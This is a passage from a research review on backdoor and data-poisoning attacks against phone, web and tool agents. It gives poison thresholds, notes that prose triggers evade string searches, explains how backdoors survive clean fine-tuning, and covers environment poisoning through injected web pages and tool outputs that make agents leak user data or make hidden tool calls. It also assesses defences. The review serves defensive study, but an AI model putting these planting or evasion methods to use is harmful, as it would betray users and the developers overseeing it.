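The study tests only three defences, all of which alter images. Resizing screenshots to 80% lowered the attack's success rate from 87.37% to 82.15%, and strong JPEG compression lowered it to 83.49%. Cropping a fifth of the image area lowered it most, to 73.08%, but also reduced the agent's clean performance by eight points. Wang and colleagues seem to have altered the screenshots that the finished agent sees, because they explain the effect of cropping by the loss of part of the trigger. The poison itself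 is in the training screenshots, and it consists of the kind of fine detail that compression discards. Compressing or slightly blurring the training data before fine-tuning would be easy to try, as would retaking the screenshots if the developer has the app at hand.

The claim about app-specific adaptation has weak support. According to the appendix, the 1,523 screenshots from the six apps were additional test data, and the default source of training data was RICO, which covers thousands of apps. So the researchers apparently tested a broadly trained agent on a few apps rather than fine-tuning one on them. A narrow training set might make the attack easier, because the screens resemble each other and one triggered screenshot can represent most of them. It might also make a drop in clean performance easier to spot.

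According to the paper's conclusion, the attack remains effective under "continual learning and few-shot adaptation", but the paper provides no evidence for continual learning. Every result in the main text and appendix comes from a single round of fine-tuning. With repeated updates, later clean data may weaken the backdoor. Each update also changes the weights, so an attacker who wants to poison the next round needs a fresh copy of the model.

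The paper's motivation also overstates how common the practice is, saying that mobile agents are often fine-tuned on small sets of user data, either on the device or in app-specific pipelines. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed didn't fine-tune at all, and Apple has dropped the adapters that came closest to this description.

### Attackers who run the training

Other studies of phone and screen agents report higher attack success rates, but mostly for attackers with more control. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentGhost, in which a malicious AI provider trains the agent and offers it to users. In *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker either fine-tunes an existing agent and uploads it to a public repository or compromises a company that serves the model. Both attackers choose the data and write the loss function. The attack most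 similar to VIBMA is in *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where the attacker supplies only data but can falsify the labels.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Labels | Amount of poison | Success rate | After later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBMA | Data only, with a copy of the base model | Unchanged | 10–50% of the set | 72–95% across goals | Not tested |
| VisualTrap | Data only | Changed | 5–10% of the set | About 94% at 10% | Still effective |
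| AgentGhost | Data and training loss | Changed | 10% of eligible steps | 91–100% across models and benchmarks | 80.6% |
| AgentRAE | Data and training loss | Changed | 2,000–5,000 examples per trigger | 90–96% with three triggers | 86.4% |

VisualTrap poisons an earlier stage of training than VIBMA does, when a model learns to find a described button or text field on a screen. Ye and colleagues added a small patch of visual noise to some screenshots and replaced the correct coordinates with the position of the patch. When a screen contains the patch, the resulting model points to it, regardless of which element it was asked to find. The backdoor still worked after they built agents on the poisoned models and fine-tuned them on clean data with LoRA. VIBMA lacks this kind of test, though the test covers only one later round of training, not a series. A reviewer could find the altered coordinates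 by checking whether the recorded position contains the element the text describes.

#### AgentGhost

AgentGhost's backdoor activates only when two conditions hold together: the user's request contains a certain phrase, and something specific has happened in the session, such as an earlier scroll or a pop-up. The agent then makes one hidden extra call, which sends out details of the device, deletes a folder or opens a malicious address, and goes on to finish the user's task. The training loss has two terms:

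total loss = λ × (separation loss) + (1 − λ) × (imitation loss)

The imitation loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on clean and poisoned steps. The separation loss pushes the model's internal representations of clean steps and of each kind of triggered step apart, so that the model doesn't confuse them. (The main experiments set λ to 1. Taken literally, this would remove the imitation term, so Cheng and colleagues probably weighted the two some other way in practice.)

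Controlling the loss mattered very little. Without the separation term, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the AndroidControl benchmark instead of 100%, and the share of exactly correct actions on clean steps was 74.4% instead of 76.4%. Two older attacks that used a fixed sentence or sentence structure as the trigger did far more damage, cutting the share of clean steps with the right type of action from 97.0% to about 73–75%. Most of AgentGhost's advantage seems to come from its choice of examples, which a malicious data supplier could make just as well. But the supplier's traces would contain a visible call to delete a folder, which anyone reading them could notice.

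The attack was much weaker at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%, and succeeded over 90% of the time at rates above 5%. The headline claim of a 1% loss in ordinary performance did not hold when the agent received only the overall goal without step-by-step instructions. In that setting, the share of steps with the right type of action fell from 86.0% to 82.9%.

Further fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean data reduced AgentGhost's success rate from 100% to 80.6% on the AITZ benchmark. Cheng and colleagues' own defence, which trains the agent to prefer correct actions to randomly chosen wrong ones, reduced it to 22.1%. But that figure counts only calls that match the attacker's exactly. The agent still made the malicious type of call in 87.5% of cases, often with different details, and such a call can still do harm, for example by deleting the wrong folder.

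#### AgentRAE

AgentRAE gets its triggers onto the screen through phone notifications. The triggers are the icons of ordinary apps, so the attacker only has to send the victim a message. Each icon sets off a different action, and a series of messages can steer the agent through several steps. Training has two phases. The first separates the model's representations of the different icons. The second teaches the model which action belongs to which icon, using a weight in the loss to balance poisoned and clean examples.

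Here, control of the training did make a difference. Luo and colleagues compared AgentRAE with simple BadNets-style poisoning, using the same kind of notifications and false labels. With three triggers, simple poisoning succeeded 37% to 82% of the time across four agents, while AgentRAE succeeded 90% to 96% of the time. Skipping AgentRAE's first phase reduced its average success on three of the agents from 92.0% to 81.3%. The icons are tiny and sit in identical notification frames, so the model has trouble telling them apart, whereas AgentGhost's trigger phrases are easy for a language model to recognise. Control over training probably helps most when the trigger is subtle or when several triggers compete.

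When the model had no backdoor, notifications containing instructions for the agent worked in at most 2.5% of cases, so poisoning gave the attacker a way to control these agents that prompt injection alone rarely provided.

The attack needs so many poisoned examples that they would be hard to slip into somebody else's data. Luo and colleagues started from 5,000 clean examples and made 5,000 poisoned ones for each trigger, and even the smaller version with over 90% success needed about 2,000 per trigger. The backdoor is also easier to notice than the paper suggests. When every available action had a trigger, between 11% and 25% of harmless notifications set off a planted action. People get a lot of notifications, so they would probably soon notice the agent misbehaving.

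The agents were also weak before the attack, when the best completed only about 12% of tasks without a wrong step. All the tests used recorded screens rather than live phones, so they measure single decisions. A more capable agent might notice that it had landed on the wrong screen and go back, or it might carry out the attacker's sequence more reliably.

Luo and colleagues tried three ways of repairing the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data worked best, but it only lowered the attack's success rate from 90.2% to 86.4%. Removing little-used neurons before fine-tuning lowered it to 88.9%, and using a cleaned copy of the model as a teacher lowered it to 89.2%. *SlowBA* (2026) describes another backdoor of this type for screen agents. The attacker slows the agent down by training it to give needlessly long responses when it sees a trigger. This attacker also has to run both supervised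 and reinforcement training.

#### Checking whether the agent reads its instructions

None of these studies tried a defence that detects a visual backdoor from the model's behaviour when triggered. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues noticed that the user's text has little effect on a model's answer when a visual trigger is present. Their method reruns the model with the same picture but replaces the text with random tokens. This normally changes the answer and makes the model less certain, but a triggered model repeats its answer with the same confidence. The method therefore flags an input if the two answers share a phrase and the average uncertainty barely changes. It needs no clean reference data or retraining, but it has to run the model a second time for every input.

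Rong and colleagues developed the method on LoRA-tuned models that answer questions about pictures, and agents may be harder because their outputs follow a fixed format, so two harmless actions can easily share a phrase. Still, VIBMA's malicious hijack makes the agent ignore what the user said, which is what the method is designed to detect. The method would probably miss AgentGhost, because half of that attack's trigger is a phrase in the user's request, and the agent behaves normally once random tokens replace that phrase.

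## How many poisoned examples a fine-tuning set needs

Most of the evidence suggests that whether a backdoor takes hold in a language model depends on the number of poisoned examples in the training set, rather than their proportion. If so, the few examples that work in one set would also work in a set a hundred times larger, whereas an attacker would need a hundred times as many if the proportion mattered. There are exceptions, and the number needed varies a lot with the planted behaviour.

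### Fixed poison and growing clean data

In the most direct test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. Each training set contained ordinary harmless instructions, poisoned examples (a harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer), and refusals (a harmful request without the trigger and an answer declining it). Each set had as many refusals as poisoned examples. Each run made one pass through its training set in random order. The researchers ran each setting five times and compared the medians.

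Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate at a given poison count. Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results with a fitted formula, where n is the size of the set and P the poison count:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^P)

Under this fit, the attack's success rate stays constant as the number of examples n grows if 0.86^P × log n stays constant, where P is the number of poisoned examples. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log n by 5/3, so P has to rise by log(5/3) / log(1/0.86), or about 3.4. The attacker therefore needs only three or four more poisoned examples for a set a hundred times larger. The exact formula deserves little trust, since Souly and colleagues warn that many others would fit and that small changes to the data produce different equations.

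They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch from English to German at a trigger. With sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The evidence is weakest for the largest set, where cost limited most settings to one run. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models.

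A high poison rate did not make the backdoored model look bad. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. Given a similar but wrong trigger, it behaved properly 93% of the time. Its score on a benchmark of easy science questions fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75%, but a model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%, so a developer comparing the two would have preferred the poisoned one.

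In the study's pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish in response to the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training set, so they don't show how often anyone could get 50 or 100 examples into a company's private fine-tuning data.

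### Why clean examples don't wash the poison out

A constant count may seem odd, because each poisoned example's share of the average loss shrinks as the number of examples, N, grows. But a larger set also means more training steps. Suppose each step uses a batch of b examples and a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step. One pass takes N/b steps. If g_p and g_c are the average gradients of the poisoned and clean examples, the total movement of the weights is roughly

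−(η/b) × (P × g_p + (N − P) × g_c)

The poison's contribution, P × g_p, does not depend on N. Clean examples could cancel it only if their gradients opposed the triggered behaviour, which is unlikely when none of them contains the trigger.

This estimate treats the gradients as fixed, although they change as the model learns, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. For example, it predicts that cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth makes an attack require 16 times as many poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues made that cut for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, an increase of 4.5 times.

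The estimate also shows that the poison's effect depends on how many times the model trains on poisoned examples. If a developer trains for a fixed number of steps instead of a full pass, a larger set does dilute the poison. A run that stops after 1,000 examples drawn from a set of 100,000 would include only about one of the set's 100 poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poisoned examples when they are packed more densely into batches. They tested this by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using batches that were 10%, 25% or 50% poison. They suggest that a model has to be trained on poisoned data for a certain number of successive steps, and that twenty poisoned examples in one batch provide only one. They expect density to matter little in realistic attacks, where poison makes up little of the data, but poison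 isn't sparse in a small fine-tuning set. If 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned and the batch size is 32, the average batch contains about three poisoned examples, or 10%, the lowest density they tested.

The order of the examples mattered more. Poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best, and developers unintentionally create this order when they shuffle the data, which is normal practice. Poison at the start mostly failed because later training on clean examples gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero, as it does in many training runs. The pattern partly reversed at very low counts. In sets of 10,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough at the start but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect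 that the earlier clean training made the backdoor harder to learn, which would mean the amount of clean data matters somewhat.

### The threshold depends on the behaviour

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a different backdoor. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the single-word answer "Sure", so the training set contained no harmful answers. They varied the number of poisoned examples, the size of the set (1,000 to 10,000 examples) and the size of the model (Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters), and took the median of three runs. The share of triggered answers that began with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the set or model. The Llama models then gave a harmful answer in 60% to 80% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to say "Sure"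 at about the same count but stopped after that word, so a model can fully learn a backdoor without producing harmful answers.

When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the data, including the ones paired with refusals, the threshold rose to about 150 poisoned examples, and the smaller Llama model answered only about 20% of triggered harmful requests. Losing the refusals may be part of the reason, because they teach the model that compliance depends on the trigger. Both this study and Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment included one refusal for every poisoned example. An attacker who couldn't count on the developer's refusals might have to supply them too, which would double the number of examples to slip in.

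A hidden tool call needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent based on Qwen3-4B to send out the user's credentials alongside its normal work when a cue appeared in the system message. In their scenario the attacker publishes the finished model, but their experiment on the amount of data also applies to an attacker who only supplies examples. They varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs and considered a backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up 49% of the set, but success became common from about 1,000.

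| Study | Planted behaviour | Training set | Passes | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo switches to German | 1,000–100,000 | 1 | 50–90 for over 80% success |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama answers "Sure" to harmful requests | 1,000–10,000 | 1 | About 50 |
| Tan and colleagues | The same, with only harmless requests in training | Not varied in the same way | 1 | About 150 |
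| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B adds a hidden tool call | 795–3,181 clean, plus poison | 2 | At least 750, usually 1,000 or more, for 90% success |

The difference may come from the task. The tool call had to contain an exact command, and the model had to learn to distinguish the trigger from very similar cues in the clean examples. The studies also used different models, learning rates and definitions of success, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes.

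Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the fine-tuning set, but their data supports this less firmly than they suggest. They report no steady trend when runs are grouped by poison rate, yet the proportion of successful runs rises from 0 of 18 at the lowest rates to 4 of 4 at the highest, with one dip in the middle. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold across their runs, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The failures below 750 poisoned examples do show that a high poison rate can't make up for a low count.

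Near a threshold, the outcome depends heavily on chance. In one of their settings, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one and 99.7% in another, a difference a developer could not have noticed by watching the loss. The choice of examples matters too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that success rose from 31% at 15 poisoned examples to over 90% at 23, and that at counts in between it varied widely across random selections of examples. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the poison count fixed, and found that success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples carried the poison. A threshold measured with randomly chosen examples is therefore an average, and an attacker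 who chooses examples carefully could succeed with fewer.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt contained the name, and none if it did not.

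Extra training time doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues propose that a model trained only on poison can't tell whether the odd behaviour goes with the task or with the trigger, since the two always occur together. Clean examples of the same task settle the matter. Their simple statistical model gives the share of the behaviour that the student picks up as

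L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly the model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

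Under the formula, an attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, because L can't exceed 1 / (1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is. In the experiment, the backdoor appeared with about 500 or more poisoned lists. More clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' backdoors survived much greater dilution, but they were also easier to learn because the poisoned examples displayed the unwanted behaviour openly.

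Most poisoning attacks probably don't need this kind of help. But the result undermines one natural check, fine-tuning a model on a suspicious batch of data by itself to see whether anything goes wrong.

Clean data also keeps a backdoor hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models almost never made the malicious call without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27. With the smallest clean set, the typical backdoored model made the malicious call on 94% of ordinary requests, which any test would reveal.

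### Are small training sets easier to poison?

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the fine-tuning set, a small set isn't especially vulnerable just because a few bad examples make up more of it. For example, 100 poisoned examples are enough for the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. They make up 10% of a set of 1,000 and 0.1% of a set of 100,000, and the attack works about equally well in both.

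Poison is easier for a developer to find in the small set. Suppose a reviewer reads examples at random and would recognise a poisoned one. Reading 30 examples from the small set gives a better than 95% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned, while the large set requires reading about 3,000 for the same chance. The reviewer might read the whole small set in a few days, but could hardly read all 100,000 examples in the large one. Neither method helps against poison that looks harmless to a reader, such as VIBMA's altered screenshots.

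It may also be harder to get enough poisoned examples into a small set. A contractor who supplies 1% of the data contributes 10 examples to a set of 1,000, too few for most of the backdoors above, but 1,000 examples to a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues make the same point about pretraining, where a larger dataset gives an attacker more opportunities to insert poison without increasing the amount required. The range Apple suggested for its adapters starts at 100 examples, and an attacker who needed 50 would have to write half of a set that size. A hidden tool call like Pallakonda and colleagues' would need more poisoned examples than the whole set contains.

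Small sets are still a concern, partly because they may get less review. A large company may have several people and automatic filters checking its data, while a small team adapting an agent to one app may accept a contractor's examples without reading them. One person may also supply most of a small set, and could then easily include 50 or 100 poisoned examples.

Another factor is the number of passes over the training set. Developers often go over a small set several times, and VIBMA's agents were trained for ten passes. By the rough estimate above, ten passes over 10 poisoned examples change the weights about as much as one pass over 100. Repeating examples probably teaches a model less than adding new ones, since it can memorise ten examples without learning a general rule. Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used one pass throughout, and Pallakonda and colleagues used two, so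 their thresholds may overstate how many poisoned examples an attacker needs when a developer trains for longer. An experiment that varied only the number of passes could test this and would need little compute.

Small fine-tuning sets don't seem inherently easier to poison than large ones. They are easier to inspect, and the danger comes mainly from developers who don't inspect them.

### Larger models

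Larger models seem to learn more readily from poisoned examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five passes on a set of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, to show a political bias, or, when the prompt gave a certain year, to write insecure code. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how much of the bad behaviour it had learned.

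A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise in the score of about 0.15 for harmful requests, 0.09 for political bias and 0.06 for insecure code, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms. Only the first two rises were statistically significant. Insecure code was the one behaviour with a trigger, so the evidence about backdoors is merely suggestive. In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger models learned less of the bad behaviour. Without that family, the trend after five passes was significant for all three behaviours.

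Bowen and colleagues varied the poison rate in sets of a fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate, and their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It does suggest that the constant count found in pretraining could result from two offsetting effects. Larger models may learn faster from each poisoned document, while the extra clean data they train on mildly dilutes the poison. Souly and colleagues consider this possibility themselves. Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that the amount of clean data matters little, because they used the same model throughout. Tan and colleagues saw no clear difference between models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but with only two sizes they could easily have missed a modest trend.

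### Where a constant count has not been shown

The finding covers backdoors with a clear trigger, planted by supervised training. General damage to a model scales differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew approximately as C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and the length of training. Under that law, spreading the same amount of poison through ten times as much data reduces the damage by a factor of 10^a. An attacker who wants to cause the same general damage therefore has to increase the amount of poison in proportion to the dataset, which is apparently unnecessary for planting a backdoor.

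Training on preferences is another likely exception. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. That would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who supplies only a tiny fraction of the ratings, as in Cursor's system.

Evidence for agents is limited. Souly and colleagues left malicious actions by agents to future work, and asked whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues' results suggest that they do, but come from one model and one type of attack. Thresholds for agents trained on collected traces need their own experiments, since one trace can contain many training examples. Nobody has tested VIBMA's altered screenshots in fine-tuning sets of different sizes, and its gradient argument gives some reason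 to expect the poisoning rate to matter. In that attack, the clean examples can counteract the poisoned ones because both show ordinary screens without a trigger.

The main experiments also did not cover sets with fewer than 1,000 examples, the size Apple suggested for basic tasks, or systems that update every few hours. Souly and colleagues' results on ordering suggest that 100 poisoned examples spread over many updates would have a different effect from 100 in a single update, because each round of clean data could weaken what the previous rounds taught.

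## A web or tool agent trained on collected traces

To train a web agent, developers often let a large, capable "teacher" model work on websites or with tools, keep the traces that look successful, and fine-tune a smaller, cheaper "student" on them. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues attacked this pipeline at three points: the traces, the student's starting weights, and the web pages and tool outputs that the teacher reads. Each attack produced agents that leaked user data in most tests that contained the attacker's trigger. The evidence is strong for poisoned traces and harder to interpret for hostile web pages.

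### How a teacher's traces become training data

The web experiments follow *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a method for collecting demonstrations without paying people to provide them. An agent explores a website without a set task. A second model then writes an instruction that the agent's steps would fulfil. If no sensible instruction fits, the method abandons that run. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B completed over 16% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, up from about 1%.

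Boisvert and colleagues ran hundreds of explorers with different personalities on Llama-3.1-70B. Every four steps, a separate copy of the model wrote a goal for the steps so far. Another copy scored how well the finished trace fit its goal, and only high-scoring traces went into the training set.

Other projects use stronger teachers. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, collected 3,000 traces from Gemini 3 Pro and kept 2,322. Their 9-billion-parameter student completed 41.5% of WebArena's tasks. The number of traces ranges from 412 in *OpenWebRL* (2026) to 51,700 in *Weblica* (2026). Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (2025), an agent small enough to run on a user's device, learned from traces that cost about $1 each.

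These pipelines filter traces by whether the agent completed its task. *Weblica* reports that its judge model agreed with people about task completion 88% of the time. But an agent can complete its task and leak data in the same run, so even a perfect judge of task completion would keep that trace.

### Two test settings

The tool experiments used τ-Bench, in which an agent serves customers by calling tools, such as one that looks up an order, while another model plays the customer. The web experiments used 165 tasks from WebArena. In both, the planted action was to send private information to the attacker's server, namely the customer's details in τ-Bench and the user's goal in WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent used the attacker's address.

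The main student models were Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the developer fine-tuned all their weights. The attacker has to know what the agent's observations look like and which actions its software accepts, because a student can't carry out a command that the software rejects. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, unlike the attacker in VIBMA.

### Poisoned traces

In the most direct attack, the attacker poses as a data supplier. For the tool setting, Boisvert and colleagues collected 4,000 successful shopping traces, then added poisoned ones in which the trigger appeared in a tool's output and the agent responded by sending off the customer's details.

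For the web setting, they started from about 45,000 steps, each pairing one page with one action. They copied some of the steps, added a trigger invisible to people to each copied page, and replaced the correct action with the leak. The originals stayed in the set, so the student saw many of the same pages with and without the trigger, which probably made the trigger easier to learn.

| Setting | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
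|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 40 traces | 1% | 0% |
| Tools | 80 traces | 2% | 1.02% |
| Tools | 100 traces | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| Web | 225 steps | 0.5% | Above zero |
| Web | 454 steps | 1% | 99.1% |

The amount of clean data stayed the same within each setting, so the poison rate and the poison count rose together. These results can't show which of the two matters, although the experiments with growing clean sets suggest that the count does. The poison counts also use different units in the two settings, since a poisoned trace is a whole conversation and a poisoned web step is a single action.

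The tool students trained for five passes over the data and the web students for two, so the 80 poisoned traces were presented 400 times in total and the 225 poisoned steps 450 times. The backdoor began to appear after about the same number of presentations in both settings. This may be a coincidence, because the batch sizes and triggers also differed.

The jump from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 traces might well occur at 70 traces or 130 if the experiment were repeated. The study's error margins seem to reflect variation between test runs rather than between training runs, and near a threshold the random seed alone can determine whether a backdoor works, as in Pallakonda and colleagues' runs.

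The attack was less effective on the smallest model. With 200 poisoned traces, it succeeded 47% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter student and about 99.7% of the time on students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger students were also more likely to apply the backdoor to new subjects. After training on shopping traces that included the 200 poisoned ones, the 7-billion-parameter student leaked data in 82% of triggered tests on airline bookings, which were not in its training set, compared with 1% for the 3-billion-parameter student. A developer who reuses a poisoned agent for a related app may therefore carry over the backdoor.

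The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the trigger. At a poison rate of 5%, a trigger written in ordinary prose succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length succeeded 8.4% of the time. Increasing the poison rate to 25% raised the random string's success rate to 59.0% but also damaged the agent's normal performance. A developer who searches the data for strange strings would therefore miss the triggers that work best.

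The 7-billion-parameter student completed 41.7% of the shopping tasks after clean training and 35.4% after training with 200 poisoned traces. Chance could explain a gap of that size, but the figures don't show that the two are equal, so Boisvert and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that poisoned students perform their tasks as well as clean ones. In practice, the developer has no cleanly trained model for comparison. They see the completion rate rise from 22.6% before fine-tuning to 35.4% after it, which looks like a success.

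### A backdoored starting model

To simulate an attacker who publishes a backdoored model, Boisvert and colleagues took tool agents trained at a 50% poison rate and web agents trained at 25%, then trained them further on clean data. Such high rates are realistic here because the attacker does the first round of training and can use as much poison as they like.

Each clean set for the tool agents had 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 70 were airline traces and the rest were general tool-calling examples. The attack still succeeded over 90% of the time after training on these sets. After clean training with LoRA on 500 or 1,000 examples, it succeeded every time. For the web agents, the researchers used the original training data with all the poison removed, and the attack again succeeded every time.

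The web result is more convincing because the researchers retrained all the weights of the tool agents at only a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor, which gave those weights less opportunity to change. In both settings, though, no clean example contained the trigger, so nothing in the new data contradicted the planted behaviour.

Boisvert and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning raised task success without removing the backdoor. This makes sense when the reward depends only on whether the agent finishes its task. (Their discussion section nevertheless describes the study as limited to supervised fine-tuning.)

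Backdoors planted even earlier can also survive. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text produced a backdoor that lasted through all later stages of agent training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), however, describes cases where a second backdoor erases an earlier one, or where the earlier trigger starts to set off the newer planted action.

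### Hostile pages and tool outputs

In environment poisoning, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output and relies on the teacher to follow them, without ever touching the dataset. In the tool experiment, a tool that looked like a compliance log returned text telling the agent to send off the customer's details. This produced 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000. In the web experiment, the instructions were in a part of the page that people can't see, and 1,242 of about 54,000 steps were poisoned. Those steps had passed both the model that wrote the goals and the model that scored the traces, but neither was meant to check for leaks.

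The trigger in this attack was the text of the injection itself, so Boisvert and colleagues tested how well prompt injection worked alone by showing the same text to the student models before fine-tuning. It worked 17% of the time on tools and 41% on the web. After fine-tuning on the poisoned traces, it worked 100% of the time on tools and 91.65% on the web. Training therefore added 83 percentage points on tools and about 51 on the web.

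Some of that increase may not come from the poison. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, and it may sometimes have failed to leak data because it was bad at issuing commands. A student fine-tuned only on clean traces would be a fairer comparison. Clean training might make a student leak more by improving its ability to follow instructions, including the attacker's, or leak less by teaching it to stick to its task.

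Boisvert and colleagues' definition of the attack goes further than their experiment. In the definition, the hostile page carries both the injection and a harmless-looking trigger, so that the trigger alone could later be enough. But the trained students were tested with the full injection present, so the experiment shows only that training made them much more likely to follow one particular injection. This is still dangerous, especially where a student had rarely followed the injection before. But the malicious instructions have to be on the page each time, so a filter on the agent's inputs has a chance of finding them.

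#### What the attacker depends on

Environment poisoning works only if the teacher follows the injected instructions. Llama-3.1-70B is a 2024 model, and a newer teacher may resist injections better. If the teacher ignores the injection, its trace shows an agent reading hostile text and continuing its task, and training on that trace should make the student more resistant.

*RAISED* (2026) uses this idea as a defence, with almost the same pipeline as the attacker's but the opposite training target. It inserts injections into the tool outputs of 10,000 clean traces, at an injection ratio of one half. It then trains the student to match the probabilities that its earlier version gave without the injections.

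The attacker also needs the teacher to encounter the hostile content often enough. *OpenWebRL*'s 412 traces cover 70 websites, or about six per site. If the owner of one site poisoned ten steps in each of its traces, there would be about 60 poisoned steps, well below the 225 that had any effect in the web experiment. *OpenWebRL* also keeps only the shortest successful trace for each task, so it would tend to discard a trace with an injected extra step if a clean attempt also succeeded. An attacker would have more influence if the traces came from thousands of visits to the same few sites, including the attacker's, or if the attacker could post on many sites at once.

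Developers can avoid some of this exposure by building their own practice sites. *Fara-1.5* (2026), the successor to Fara-7B, added environments such as a calendar filled with generated data so that the agent could practise logging in, buying things and sending messages, which it can't safely do on the open web. As a side effect, strangers can't edit those pages.

*Fox in the Henhouse* describes a similar attack on conventional reinforcement learning rather than language models. An untrusted third-party agent corrupts the data only by acting legitimately in the shared environment. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack's peak success rate was over 90%.

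### Screening the traces before training

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, on the poisoned datasets. Each cell below gives the true-positive rate (the share of poisoned examples the guardrail caught), followed by the false-positive rate.

| Guardrail | Planted traces, web | Planted traces, tools | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, tools |
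|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
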